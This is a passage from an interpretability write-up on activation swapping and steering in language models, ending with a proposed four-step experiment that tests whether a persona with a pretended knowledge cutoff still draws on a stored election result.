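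This experiment reversed truth in general rather than one forbidden fact, and Bob has little characterization. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed or swapped a specific forbidden fact inside a model while it played a persona. The closest recent work on personas steers the character itself. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) suggests that adding a "Marie Curie" direction can change a model's style but can't supply biographical knowledge missing from the context.

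Studies without personas show that swapping activations can change a model's output as intended. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), researchers gave a model one game board and inserted activations from another. The model chose the best move for the other board in 66 of 100 cases with the swap, compared with 10 without it, when it did so by mistake. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a stronger effect in models that predict the behaviour of two interacting agents. Replacing a model's representation of one agent's belief moved its predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief should produce.

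An experiment that changes a model's activations needs its own controls. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that inserting activations from correctly answered questions corrected more than half of 42 wrong answers. Scrambled activations also corrected 31%, because they pushed the model towards "yes", so only the difference between the two rates is evidence that the inserted information mattered.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could read how committed an agent was to its next action, but steering produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random direction. The researchers had changed only certain layers and directions, so they did not conclude that the information was irrelevant. They also had no direction known to work, so they could not confirm that their method could change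 the agent's actions at all.

A test under a persona could use an election held after a forecaster's pretended cutoff:

1. Outside the role-play, find a swap that makes the model name the losing candidate as the winner.
2. Make the same swap while the persona forecasts the election, and measure the change in its stated probability.
3. Repeat the forecast with a swap of the same size that affects an unrelated fact.
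4. Make the first swap again with a persona who lives after the election and may use the result.

If the forecast moves towards the loser in the second step but not in the third, the stored result was influencing it, even if the persona never mentioned the outcome. If the forecast stays the same while the swap still works in the first and fourth steps, the forecast probably didn't depend on that stored copy of the result. It could still depend on another copy, or on the model's knowledge of later events.
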